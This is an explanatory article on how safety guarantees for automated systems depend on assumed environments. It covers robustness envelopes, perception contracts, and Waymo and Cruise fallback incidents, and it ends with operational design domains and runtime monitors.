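1. They add every possible transition to the environment and combine the result with the system and the property in one large diagram. Some of its states are violations of P.
2. A solver may block any added transition, but none of the expected ones. It finds the states from which the expected transitions alone never lead to a violation.
3. For each group of these safe states, it blocks the added transitions that would leave the group. The transitions that remain form a tolerated deviation.
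4. It discards every deviation that is contained in another.

This still takes exponential time in the worst case, because there are exponentially many groups. One shortcut is to skip groups whose states aren't connected to each other, since they add nothing new. The constraints on what is feasible also reduce the work. For a medical pump, they cut the number of safe states from 1,396 to 34.

### Two machines that pass the same test

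The main case study compares two radiotherapy machines, the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20. A design flaw in the Therac-25 caused radiation overdoses, several of them fatal, while the Therac-20 had no such record. In the expected environment, a nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses enter, waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. The safety property is that the machine never fires X-rays unless a component called the flattener is in place. Both machines have this property in the expected environment, so ordinary verification can't distinguish them.

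Design A is at least as robust as design B if every deviation in B's envelope is contained in some deviation in A's. By this definition, the Therac-20 is strictly more robust than the Therac-25. It tolerates a nurse who types "e", presses the up arrow and changes the choice to "x". If the nurse then presses enter and fires quickly, the Therac-25 can give the patient an unflattened X-ray beam, because the turntable that carries the flattener is still moving. The Therac-20 has hardware interlocks that prevent this.

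Meira-Góes and colleagues then changed the Therac-25's software model so that it ignores the keyboard from the "beam ready" message until the turntable is in position. The repaired design is exactly as robust as the Therac-20. The largest environment that either tolerates has 26 transitions, compared with 21 for the faulty design.

The example demonstrates the comparison convincingly, but it doesn't show that the method can find an unknown fault. The model follows Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation of the accidents, so it already included the moving turntable. The repair also shows why the envelope can't be the only measure. A terminal that permanently blocked the keyboard would tolerate every deviation because it would never fire the beam, but it couldn't be used to treat patients.

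The other case studies revealed different kinds of weakness. The times are for a laptop, using the shortcut.

| Model | System states | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | 21 | Less robust than the Therac-20 | 4.9 s |
| Therac-25, repaired | 19 | As robust as the Therac-20 | 0.9 s |
| Therac-20 | 11 | Tolerates a nurse who corrects the beam type | 0.6 s |
| Voting machine | 13 | Same envelope for a strict and a looser property | 0.4–0.5 s |
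| Oyster travel card | 17 | Tolerates no deviation | 0.5 s |
| Pain-relief pump | 105 | Unsafe if unplugged unexpectedly | 1.9 s |

Without the shortcut, the program ran out of its five minutes on every one of these models.

With the voting machine, a voter may leave the booth before confirming, and a corrupt official can then go in and change the vote, as happened in an American fraud. The strict property is that the official can never select, vote or confirm, while the looser one is only that the official can never confirm. Contrary to what one would expect, this machine tolerates no more under the looser property than under the strict one, because an official who can confirm can also select and vote. Meira-Góes and colleagues suggest asking for the voter's password again at confirmation.

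These models are all small, and they limit what the envelope can contain because an added transition can only join existing states by existing actions. If the nurse's diagram has no state for a power cut, the Therac envelope provides no information about power cuts. Meira-Góes and colleagues list extra environment states as future work, along with random behaviour, systems that see only part of their environment, and task requirements. Task requirements matter most for the unused car, since a method that also checked the task would give it an empty envelope.

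### Perception contracts

A camera's environment can't be drawn as a diagram with a few states. The error in a reading depends on the light, the weather and the position of the vehicle, and nobody has a specification for the neural network that interprets the picture. Sayan Mitra's group supplies the missing specification with a perception contract. Let x be the true state of the vehicle, such as its position and heading, and h(x, e) the state that its perception software reports in environment e. A contract M gives a set M(x) of acceptable reports for each x. It must meet two conditions:

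$$\begin{aligned}&\text{conformance: } h(x,e)\in M(x)\ \text{ for every } x \text{ considered and every } e\in E,\\ &\text{correctness: the vehicle stays safe if each report can be any member of } M(x).\end{aligned}$$

Together these imply that the real vehicle stays safe throughout E. In the speedometer example, M allows readings within 5 mph of the true speed. M must be narrow enough for the safety proof to succeed, but wide enough for the real camera to meet the contract.

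*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this to search for E. Its program starts with a wide range of conditions, collects perception errors in simulation and fits a contract to them. If it can't prove safety with that contract, it narrows the range of conditions or starting positions and fits another. If the fitted contracts become accurate as the range narrows, the search ends with either a set of conditions and a proof of safety, or a condition in which the system fails.

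They applied the program to a prototype landing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft down a 3° slope, starting 2,300 m out and about 120 m up. The aircraft has to stay inside a set of permitted positions until it touches down. In a second study, a drone flew through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulator. The aircraft model has six dimensions and the drone model has twelve, compared with three for the lane-keeping car in the group's earlier work. In both studies the program found conditions in which it could prove that the vehicle meets its requirement. For the aircraft, it also found conditions that could cause a violation, such as a sun low on the horizon.

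The safe conditions did not always form a simple range, so a combination of lighting halfway between two safe ones could be unsafe. An airline would find such a result harder to use than a rule like "land only in daylight", but a simple rule would have to leave out some safe conditions or include unsafe ones.

Conformance is also only statistical, because nobody can test every picture. If a share $\hat p$ of n random samples falls within the contract, then with confidence 1 − δ the true share p is at least

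$$\hat p-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The testers need about 23,000 samples to be 99% confident that the true share is no more than one percentage point below the measured one, and 2.3 million to narrow that margin to a tenth of a point. The formula strictly applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, but the program fits the contract to the same samples, so a careful tester would check the contract on fresh samples.

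The proof of correctness, however, holds only if every report is within the contract. Suppose a landing takes a minute and the camera makes ten reports a second. With 99% conformance, about six of the 600 reports will fall outside the contract. Those six may do no harm, but the proof doesn't cover that landing. The 99% figure also depends on how the testers chose their samples, so it applies to real landings only if the weather and light in the samples resemble those at the airport.

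According to Quanta Magazine, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing these guarantees in early 2024 while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aircraft that year. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing said that estimating the uncertainty itself is one of the biggest challenges, because he thinks most errors come from things people wrongly believe they know.

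### Using the contract on the road

A contract gives the acceptable reports for a known position, but a moving car has only the report. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore turn it around. For each report y, they estimate the set of all true states that could have produced it,

$$M^{-1}(y)=\{\,x : y\in M(x)\,\},$$

and let the car act as if the most dangerous of these were true. If the camera reports a gap of 30 m to the car ahead in fog, and the true gap could be anything from 20 to 40 m, the car brakes for 20 m.

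Miao and colleagues tested this in simulation on a cruise-control system that uses two existing neural networks to find vehicles and lane markings. The original system became unsafe in 45 scenarios with varying weather and roads. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them (73%). They attribute the 12 failures to contracts that did not fully match the real errors, which they had estimated from data with another neural network.

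The correction should interfere as little as possible, to rule out a car that always brakes and stops, but this is only a soft requirement. In the corrected scenarios, journeys took 2.8% longer on average. That increase is small, but it covers only scenarios where the original system was unsafe. A cautious correction may also slow the car when the original system would have been fine, and the 2.8% doesn't include that delay.

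In this work perception is learned, but the controller that acts on it is assumed to be safe when perception is perfect. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) extends the idea to controllers learned by trial and error. It describes a deviation by the values of quantities such as the wind, the vehicle's mass or an error in its sensors or steering, and defines a controller's tolerance as the set of all deviations under which the system still meets its specification. Unlike the transition diagrams, its models allow random behaviour.

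People still choose which environmental factors to vary. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the ones that matter most. If the experts list only fog, rain and light, the guarantee doesn't cover mud on the lens.

### How often the world leaves the envelope

An envelope doesn't show how often conditions will fall outside it. The car that is safe with any pedestrian at least 1.58 seconds from its path has the same envelope beside a school as on an empty industrial road, but pedestrians will be closer than that far more often at the school. The part missing from the Therac-25's envelope mattered so much because people commonly mistype a letter and correct it. If the machine had failed only when a nurse pressed forty keys in a particular order, its envelope would still have been smaller than the Therac-20's, but patients would have been much safer.

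Comparisons between designs have the same gap. Suppose one delivery robot tolerates rain but not gravel, and another does the reverse. Neither envelope contains the other, so neither robot is more robust by the definition that ranked the two Therac machines. The right choice depends on local weather and roads, so a buyer in a wet city with paved streets should choose the first. An operating domain derived from recorded data would supply that information, and the buyer could then check how much of the domain lies inside each robot's envelope.

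## Whether stopping is a safe fallback

However well a car's envelope matches its operating domain, the car will sometimes meet conditions outside the envelope and need a fallback. For a driverless car, the fallback nearly always ends in a stop, and worst-case guarantees usually depend on that stop being safe.

Too much caution makes a driverless car less useful. If a stationary car can do harm, too much caution can also reduce safety, and the proof may have no safe state for the car to end in. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, defends waiting as the cautious choice when its software is unsure. San Francisco's emergency services have had to work around Waymo's stationary cars, and have documented the problems that waiting can cause for other people.

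### The minimal risk condition

Standards use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state in which a fallback ends. The 2021 edition of SAE J3016, a vocabulary for driving automation published by the engineering society SAE International, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The two common fallbacks, pulling over and stopping in the lane, can both end in this condition.

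A "minimal" risk is lower than the alternatives but may still be high. The definition also counts only the risk of a crash, so a car blocking the exit of a fire station can meet it. If P also includes a condition such as "does not hold up emergency vehicles", many stopping places are no longer safe.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker sends advice rather than taking control of the car, and the car then usually drives on.

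Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first full account, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also admits that the outage produced a spike in confirmation requests, and that the backlog added to congestion. In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gives the sequence:

1. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours.
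2. At about 3 p.m. the company began recalling some cars, because its own buildings had lost power.
3. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal. Cars that were waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some of them at intersections.
4. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

The Voice of San Francisco reports that, at a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said they had not acted sooner because they wanted riders to reach their destinations and because the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. They also disclosed that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

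### How a queue forms

The rule to wait for confirmation works well if cars need help at different times. In a constructed example, 800 cars share ten remote workers, who can each handle one request a minute. If a car normally drives for two hours between requests, the fleet sends fewer than seven requests a minute and the workers keep up easily.

Now suppose an outage halves the time between requests to one hour. The fleet would send about 13 a minute, but the workers can answer only ten. The queue grows until enough cars are stuck in it to bring the flow of new requests down to ten a minute. With N cars, an average of Z minutes of driving between requests and X answers a minute, each request then takes about

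$$R=\frac{N}{X}-Z=\frac{800}{10}-60=20\ \text{minutes}.$$

Doubling the number of requests per hour of driving has increased the delay from about a minute to 20 minutes, and about 200 cars are stationary at any time. Four more workers would prevent most of this delay. A company that tested one car at one dark signal would not see this delay, because the harm comes from many cars needing help at once.

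Like the delivery robot's delays in a flood, the requests had a common cause, the power outage. The outage also disrupted several safeguards at once. It knocked out the traffic signals, tied up the remote workers, cut power at Waymo's own buildings and, according to the company, slowed its answers on the phone line for police and fire crews.

The queue doesn't explain every problem. The first fire crew to reach the burning substation arrived at 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before requests rose, and had to spend time moving a Waymo car to make room for other crews.

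### What the records count

That incident comes from the city's own account, the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed jointly with the police, fire and emergency management departments. Most of the reliable figures come from that filing and Waymo's.

| What was counted | Number | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. | 829 | Some were there only briefly |
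| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 | Includes ordinary congestion and other causes |
| Cars that staff or others had to retrieve | about 63 | Includes cars parked out of the way |
| Separate incidents in city records, 2 p.m. to midnight | 42 | Busy staff left many unrecorded |
| Fire department responses hindered | 3 | Covers only incidents in dispatch records |

Over 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In its summary of the hearing, SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports the stops as "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis", but there were only 829 cars, which means many must have stopped more than once. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than four dark signals for each one where they made a long stop.

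An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Dispatchers sent the ambulance at 5:14 p.m., first called Waymo's hotline about the car at 5:28, and at 5:55 were still asking when help would come. At another fire, a Waymo car completely blocked the street an additional fire unit needed, and a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city sent Waymo its first message to avoid the area. Immobilised cars also held up public transit in seven of the 42 incidents, once for 41 minutes.

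Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The emergency number also received about 40% more calls than usual that night. A smaller version of the problem had occurred in the city on 8 June 2025, when five calls to the hotline produced no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

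SFMTA adds that reports were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending a service stops new trips, but cars already on the road still have to drive through the same dark intersections to return to their depots. A fallback for a whole fleet therefore takes time, and works best if the company starts it before the roads are congested.

### What Waymo changed

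Waymo now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and can mark a region as having a blackout. At the hearing, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain said that, as a result, cars that meet dark signals in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

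These changes should shorten the queue in the next blackout. They also replace a human check with an assumption about the environment, namely that a dark signal in a marked area has only lost power and the car can treat it as a four-way stop. The city had complained about the cars waiting, and Waymo has decided that going ahead is better in this situation.

The remedy covers a known cause, but other events can make many cars need help at once. Philip Koopman, the computer engineer who co-wrote the critique of the RSS following distance, called the outage "a shot across the bow" in a Reuters analysis republished by Cyprus Mail. He said an earthquake would have been a problem.

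### Gridlock and floods in 2026

Heavy traffic, rather than dark signals, caused the next mass stoppage. It trapped Waymo cars in and around San Francisco's Presidio park after the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens of cars, SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports about a dozen, and Waymo said only "several". Some stood so long that their batteries ran out and trucks had to tow them away. A stopped electric car that keeps its computers running is therefore not in a stable state, because after enough hours it becomes an obstacle that can't move even when the road clears.

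SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that a line of Waymo cars waited behind a disabled Waymo at the corner of Lake and Arguello streets instead of driving around it. Human drivers behind them gradually realized that the whole line was stuck and overtook it. Waiting behind a stationary vehicle is usually correct, but when both cars run the same software, one car's fallback stop can cause the next car to stop too.

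On the same night, at least two Waymo cars made the opposite mistake and drove through lit fireworks. One, which was empty, caught fire.

On 18 November 2026, a storm brought San Francisco its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. Waymo had watched the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road, but several still stopped in flooded streets before the company suspended the service at about 11 a.m. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) gives the mayor's count of at least five stopped cars. One stood in the least flooded lane, which other drivers needed. A passenger in another waited half an hour at a flooded intersection before remote staff got the car into the right-hand lane.

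When more storms approached the following week, Waymo paused the service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, before they arrived. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

Leaving the car unused, as in the earlier example, is a sensible choice here for a few days. Stopping is much safer before a trip than halfway through one, because a car at its depot doesn't block an ambulance, but nobody gets a ride during the pause. The pause also has to start early enough, and on 18 November it started after the streets had flooded.

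### When the car should have stopped

Waymo's cars had behaved differently in floods that spring. On 20 April 2026, an empty one drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the current swept it into Salado Creek, where a passenger could have drowned. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles and, after further flooding in Atlanta, paused its service in six cities.

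TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026) infers that Waymo afterwards chose to make its cars stop whenever they can't tell whether water is passable, which moved the problem from creeks to intersections. This fits the events, but no published evidence shows that the recall caused the stops in November. A deep puddle could have stalled some of those cars regardless of their software.

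Other cases involve cars that kept going. In September 2025, a Waymo car drove around a school bus that had its lights flashing and stop signs out. After more such incidents, the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December. On freeways, its cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones, and one tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state on 11 November 2026, even though Waymo had made corrections after similar incidents in May.

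The recall report for the May incidents, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), gives "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" as one possible cause. More caution about one danger can therefore mean less caution about another. Adjusting a single overall caution setting would not have fixed these cars, and stopping in a fast lane would also have been dangerous.

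### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

In the worst known case, the fallback itself injured someone. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over out of traffic. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about six metres before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

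Cruise recalled its fleet of 950 cars that November to change what the software did after a collision, so that a car would more often stay where it was. Regulators withdrew its permit, and Cyprus Mail describes this as eventually leading the company to cease operations. (Regulators also accused Cruise of withholding information about the dragging, so the manoeuvre was not the only reason for its troubles.)

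Pulling over is usually the considerate thing to do. City officials wished Waymo's cars had done it during the blackout, and a stop in the lane was the problem for the ambulance in December 2025. But for the woman under the Cruise car, pulling over was disastrous, and stopping in the lane was right. The car has to choose between pulling over and stopping in the lane when its software may already have misunderstood what is happening.

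A claim that a system "falls back to a safe state" is therefore a guarantee like any other, and it needs its own set of environments in which it holds. For a self-driving car that stops, the description of that set should cover, for instance, what the car can still sense after a crash, how long it may stand in one place, who else may need the road, and how many other cars may have stopped at the same time.

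### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 157 on lane-keeping requires a minimum risk manoeuvre when the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. In the basic form of this manoeuvre, the car slows down within its lane, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s², and switches on its hazard lights. This suits a car with a driver who can move it afterwards, but a driverless taxi has nobody to do that. The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems in general also uses the minimal risk condition as the end point of a fallback.

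California's rules cover more of what happens after a car stops. AB 1777, a state law in force since July 2026, requires companies to keep a telephone line for emergency services and to fit cars with a two-way voice link. Emergency officials can also mark an area electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Leaving is a task requirement that a stationary car fails, so stopping is no longer legally sufficient in a marked area.

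At the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted "the 30 seconds that the law requires" for answering emergency calls with the 50 minutes the city had just described. On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted rules that let it restrict a fleet in specific ways, as it later did on freeways, and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. TuttoTech reports that fines for robotaxis that obstruct emergency vehicles will begin in 2028.

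Federal regulators have mostly acted through investigations and recalls after a fault has appeared on the road. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that the federal government should regulate remote assistance and require backup for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both want operators to meet extra conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. San Francisco asks the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, because 1,000 stationary cars could block an evacuation, while 100 are a nuisance.

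### Is a stop still better than a wrong move?

Operators can reply that all these problems are less harmful than a wrong move, because a blocked street delays people while a collision at an intersection can kill them within a second. Waymo explains that its cars wait for an answer to avoid "inappropriately proceeding through an intersection". The company can also point to crash statistics that are much better than those of average human drivers.

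This reply is convincing for a single unsure car on an ordinary day, when an answer comes quickly. It becomes weaker as the wait gets longer, because the harm done by a stationary car depends on how long it stands and on how many others are blocking the streets around it. Waiting is the safer choice only if

$$qH > C(t,n),$$

where q is the chance that crossing without confirmation causes a crash, H is the average harm from such a crash, and C is the expected harm from blocking the road for t minutes while n other cars do the same. A blackout raises both t and n, so a rule that is right on most days can be wrong on the day when it matters most.

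Nobody has published q, the probability that crossing a dark signal without confirmation causes a crash. Suppose all 1,593 long stops were cars waiting at dark signals. If q is 1 in 1,000, the waits prevented about 1.6 crashes, which might justify that evening's delays. If q is 1 in 100,000, they prevented about 0.016 crashes, while delaying an ambulance and hindering two fire responses.

The incidents show that a stop can harm people other than passengers, that one event can immobilise many cars, and that pulling over can injure someone. They don't show how often any of this happens, because reporters film cars that block an intersection, not cars that avoided a collision by waiting briefly. They also don't show whether driverless cars cause more or fewer injuries overall, including injuries from delays to ambulances.

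Even the rise from six incidents on the previous Saturday to 42 is hard to interpret. San Francisco concedes that the effects of the cars are difficult to separate from those of the outage. Human drivers were stuck in the same traffic, and the city has no comparable count of the ambulances they delayed. Its filing also doesn't include the outcome for the patient whose ambulance came 40 minutes late.

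Much of the missing information already exists. The Public Utilities Commission requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its quarterly reports, so the city can't see them. Waymo also withheld the December total at first, then released it three weeks later while maintaining that such figures are confidential. At the hearing, according to SFCTA, the company declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it has for each car.

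San Francisco wants the number, duration and location of the stops. It could then match each stop to the routes of ambulances and fire engines and estimate C. Estimating q would require Waymo to publish how often its cars crash or nearly crash when they cross a dark signal without confirmation, which it can now measure in marked outages. Its records of remote assistance would also help. If workers told the car not to go in one request out of ten, the wait was preventing many mistakes, but if they approved nearly every request, most of the cars standing at dark signals on 20 December could have driven on.

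## Whether real environments can be described and checked

Every guarantee with a restricted environment set E relies on a description of the environment, such as a limit on how hard other cars brake, a list of permitted weather or a table of how often roads flood. A driverless car also relies on one when it crosses a dark junction because its operator has marked the area as a blackout. If the description is wrong, even a correct proof may not apply to the car on the road.

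Critics such as Dietterich, Rueß and Burton doubt that anyone can describe an open setting, such as a city, well enough. Defenders answer that a description only has to cover the conditions that matter for one property, and that the system has to notice when it has left them. The two sides therefore disagree about whether people can write down the relevant conditions and whether a machine can check them while it is running.

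### What researchers write down

The best evidence on current practice is a survey, *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025). It covers 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on controlling, verifying and monitoring software-controlled machines, and lists 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees extracted from them.

They begin with a rule that links a proof about a model to a claim about the world:

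$$(m,x\models\hat G)\ \wedge\ (u\models A)\ \Rightarrow\ (w,e\models G).$$

Here m is the model, x is the data and other material that went into the design, w is the real system, e is the conditions it meets, and u is all four together. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model has property Ĝ and the assumptions A are true, then the real system has the corresponding property G. In the speedometer example, Ĝ is that a modelled car with its needle at 25 never exceeds 30 mph, and A is that the real instrument is never wrong by more than 5. No proof about the model can establish A, because A compares the model with the world. (A is wider here than a condition on the environment, since it may also concern the model or the data.)

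Li and colleagues recorded each paper's guarantee, the conditions it needed, and the stated consequences if a condition failed. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 labels, revising the labels until they fitted all the material, and then grouped the labels into four broad categories. They left out assumptions that no observation could refute, such as that the environment "behaves reasonably". Some shares in the table come from subtracting one of their published figures from another.

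| What the assumption is about | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| How the model simplifies the system | 35.5% |
| Whether the model fits the real system | 14.3% |
| Timing, actuators and physical dynamics | about 13% |
| Simulators, risk maps and other fixed tools | 10.0% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |
| The environment and other agents in it | 7.1% |
| The states the system may start from | 6.0% |
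| Properties of neural networks | about 4% |
| Human behaviour, faults and attacks | about 2% |

Half the labels concern the model itself. Safety guarantees relied on assumptions about perception even less often than performance guarantees did, although a car that fails to detect a pedestrian is unsafe however accurate its braking model is. Papers on systems containing neural networks usually treated the network as an ordinary mathematical function, without stating anything specific about it. Many safety guarantees also held only from particular starting states, so two "robust" methods may work from sets of starting states that don't overlap.

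An assumption about sensing can be exact. One paper in the survey assumes that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. With m = 10 and k = 2, an engineer could check this assumption from the sensor's log alone.

The survey covers only research papers, and a manufacturer may keep assumptions in internal documents that a paper has no room for. It leaves out research on security and on interaction with people, which partly explains the last row. Assigning the labels also took judgement, and Li and colleagues concede that the broadest label, for simplifications in the model, may include some assumptions about sensing. Their results show that researchers often don't write down the conditions their proofs need, which is a weaker conclusion than the critics' claim that nobody could.

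### An operating domain as code

Engineers usually write an operational design domain in ordinary language, which software can't check. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, turn it into code in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuring its products. They follow the international standard ISO 34503, which divides a domain into scenery, environmental conditions and moving elements such as traffic. Part of their definition of a road, slightly condensed, is:

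```
lane_dimension : Float (isBetween(2.7, 3.2))
speed_limit : Float (isBetween(0, speed_limit_global))
direction_of_travel : "right_hand_travel" | "left_hand_travel"
```

If an engineer enters a lane width of 3.5 metres, which is common on motorways, the program rejects it. The direction of travel has no default value, so the engineer has to choose one. In the example, the region is Sweden, traffic keeps to the right, and the speed limit is 15 with an overall maximum of 30. The speeds have no unit, and 15 metres per second is more than three times as fast as 15 km/h. Testing software can read the finished description, check whether a test scenario lies inside the domain, and help generate new scenarios that do.

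The program can only check that the description follows its own rules. It can't establish that the car is safe in a 2.7-metre lane, that the car can measure lane width, or that lane width matters.

The way a domain is defined determines whether a guarantee covers conditions that nobody thought of. A restrictive definition, which Skoglund and colleagues use, includes only what it lists, while a permissive definition includes everything it doesn't rule out. If neither mentions lit fireworks in the road, the guarantee covers them only under the permissive definition, even though nobody has tested the car with fireworks. Under a strict reading of the restrictive definition, a car would often be outside its domain, because streets are full of unlisted things. A guarantee over a permissive domain with few exclusions is close to a guarantee over every environment.

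### Domains derived from data

When experts can't list the conditions, engineers can try to derive them from recordings. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, do this at the German Aerospace Center. Each recording is a point whose coordinates are measurements such as speed and altitude. Their method works as follows:

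1. Put a "bump" around every recorded point. Its height $\alpha_i$ is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. Bumps are wider where recorded points lie close together.
2. Combine the bumps into one score for any condition x:

$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_i\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

3. If some conditions are known to lie outside the domain, shrink the bumps that reach them until the score there is below a chosen limit.
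4. Use recordings held back from the earlier steps to set a threshold. Conditions that score at least this much count as inside.

For example, if two bumps each have a height of 0.6 at some condition, that condition's score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. Conformal prediction, the method that sizes the uncertainty regions around pedestrians, sets the threshold, which limits how often the domain wrongly excludes conditions like the recorded ones.

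Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two experimental systems that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft, one by climbing or descending and one by turning. They chose these systems because their true domains are known. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and tested each derived domain on a million further states. They allowed the threshold to exclude 10% of states like the recorded ones.

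Over 99% of the test states that the method accepted were inside the true domain, but it accepted only 59% of the states inside the vertical system's domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's. These acceptance rates don't contradict the 10% limit, because many test states came from parts of the true domain that the recordings didn't cover. For the same reason, they don't show how much of an ordinary flight the derived domain would exclude.

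A simpler method draws the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the recorded points. In a test where part of the vertical system's domain was off limits, that region wrongly included 55% of the forbidden states. The bumps included 4.2%, and 0.55% after they were shrunk using the forbidden states in the data.

Christensen and colleagues point out that a derived domain shows where data are plentiful, not where the system is safe. If the recorded drivers often follow too closely, following too closely will be inside the domain. A safe condition that never occurred during recording will be outside it. A monitor can therefore use the method to check whether present conditions resemble past ones, but someone still has to show that the system was safe in those past conditions.

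### Monitors that detect departure

A monitor compares conditions with the domain while the system is running. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, design one for a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian who was hidden from view, and trace its possible causes to conditions that sensors can measure. They divide each condition into numerical classes. Heavy rain, for instance, is at least 0.77 cm an hour, and the worst class of fog is visibility below 60 m. During a drive, a probability model uses the readings to estimate how likely the car's object detector is to work correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is.

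They also adjust the domain's boundaries using simple rules that a program learns from simulated drives. Under one set of light and visibility conditions, for example, a car is inside the domain at 40 km/h and outside it at 50 km/h. A person needs to check the published rules before anyone relies on them. At 60 km/h in dry weather, one rule puts the car inside the domain and another puts it outside. At the same speed in very heavy rain, one pair of rules puts the car inside when visibility is 2 km but outside when it is 3 km, even though the air is clearer. The program may have had too few simulated drives to learn from, or a condition may have been left out of the published rules.

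Even a monitor with sensible boundaries makes mistakes, and false alarms are a particular problem when departures are rare. In a hypothetical example, a car drives for ten hours a day and spends 1% of that time, or six minutes, outside its domain. Its monitor raises an alarm during 95% of the time outside the domain and 2% of the time inside it. Each day it misses 18 seconds outside the domain and gives nearly 12 minutes of false alarms, so about two thirds of its alarm time is false. If each alarm makes the car stop, the monitor may obstruct traffic more than the bad conditions do. A less sensitive monitor would give fewer false alarms but miss more departures.

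Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), working at the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's defence research laboratory, ask whether a useful monitor is possible. Its designers need a region of operation that is safe and effective, and they need to describe that region in terms that are easier to verify than the machine-learning software the monitor protects. A region that contains only "stationary in the depot" would be safe and easy to verify, but not effective.

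Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish large changes in the environment from subtle ones. A simple light sensor can detect when it is too dark for a drone's camera. Detecting that pictures differ slightly from those in the training data takes several measurements and is much less certain. One technique is to make small changes to a picture and check whether the software's answer stays the same. This can show that the software's answer is uncertain, but they reject it as a check on the environment because software can give the same wrong answer to every version of an unfamiliar picture.

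Combining several sensors improves reliability only if they fail at different times. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a majority vote among five independent sensors, each right 90% of the time, would be right 99.1% of the time. If heavy rain makes all five fail at once, the vote does not help in heavy rain, when the monitor matters most.

### How a safety case treats the environment

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The University of York publishes a method for writing one, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), updated in July 2026. The developer must argue the two parts of the main claim separately: that the system is safe enough inside its defined operating context, and that it remains safe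 enough outside it.

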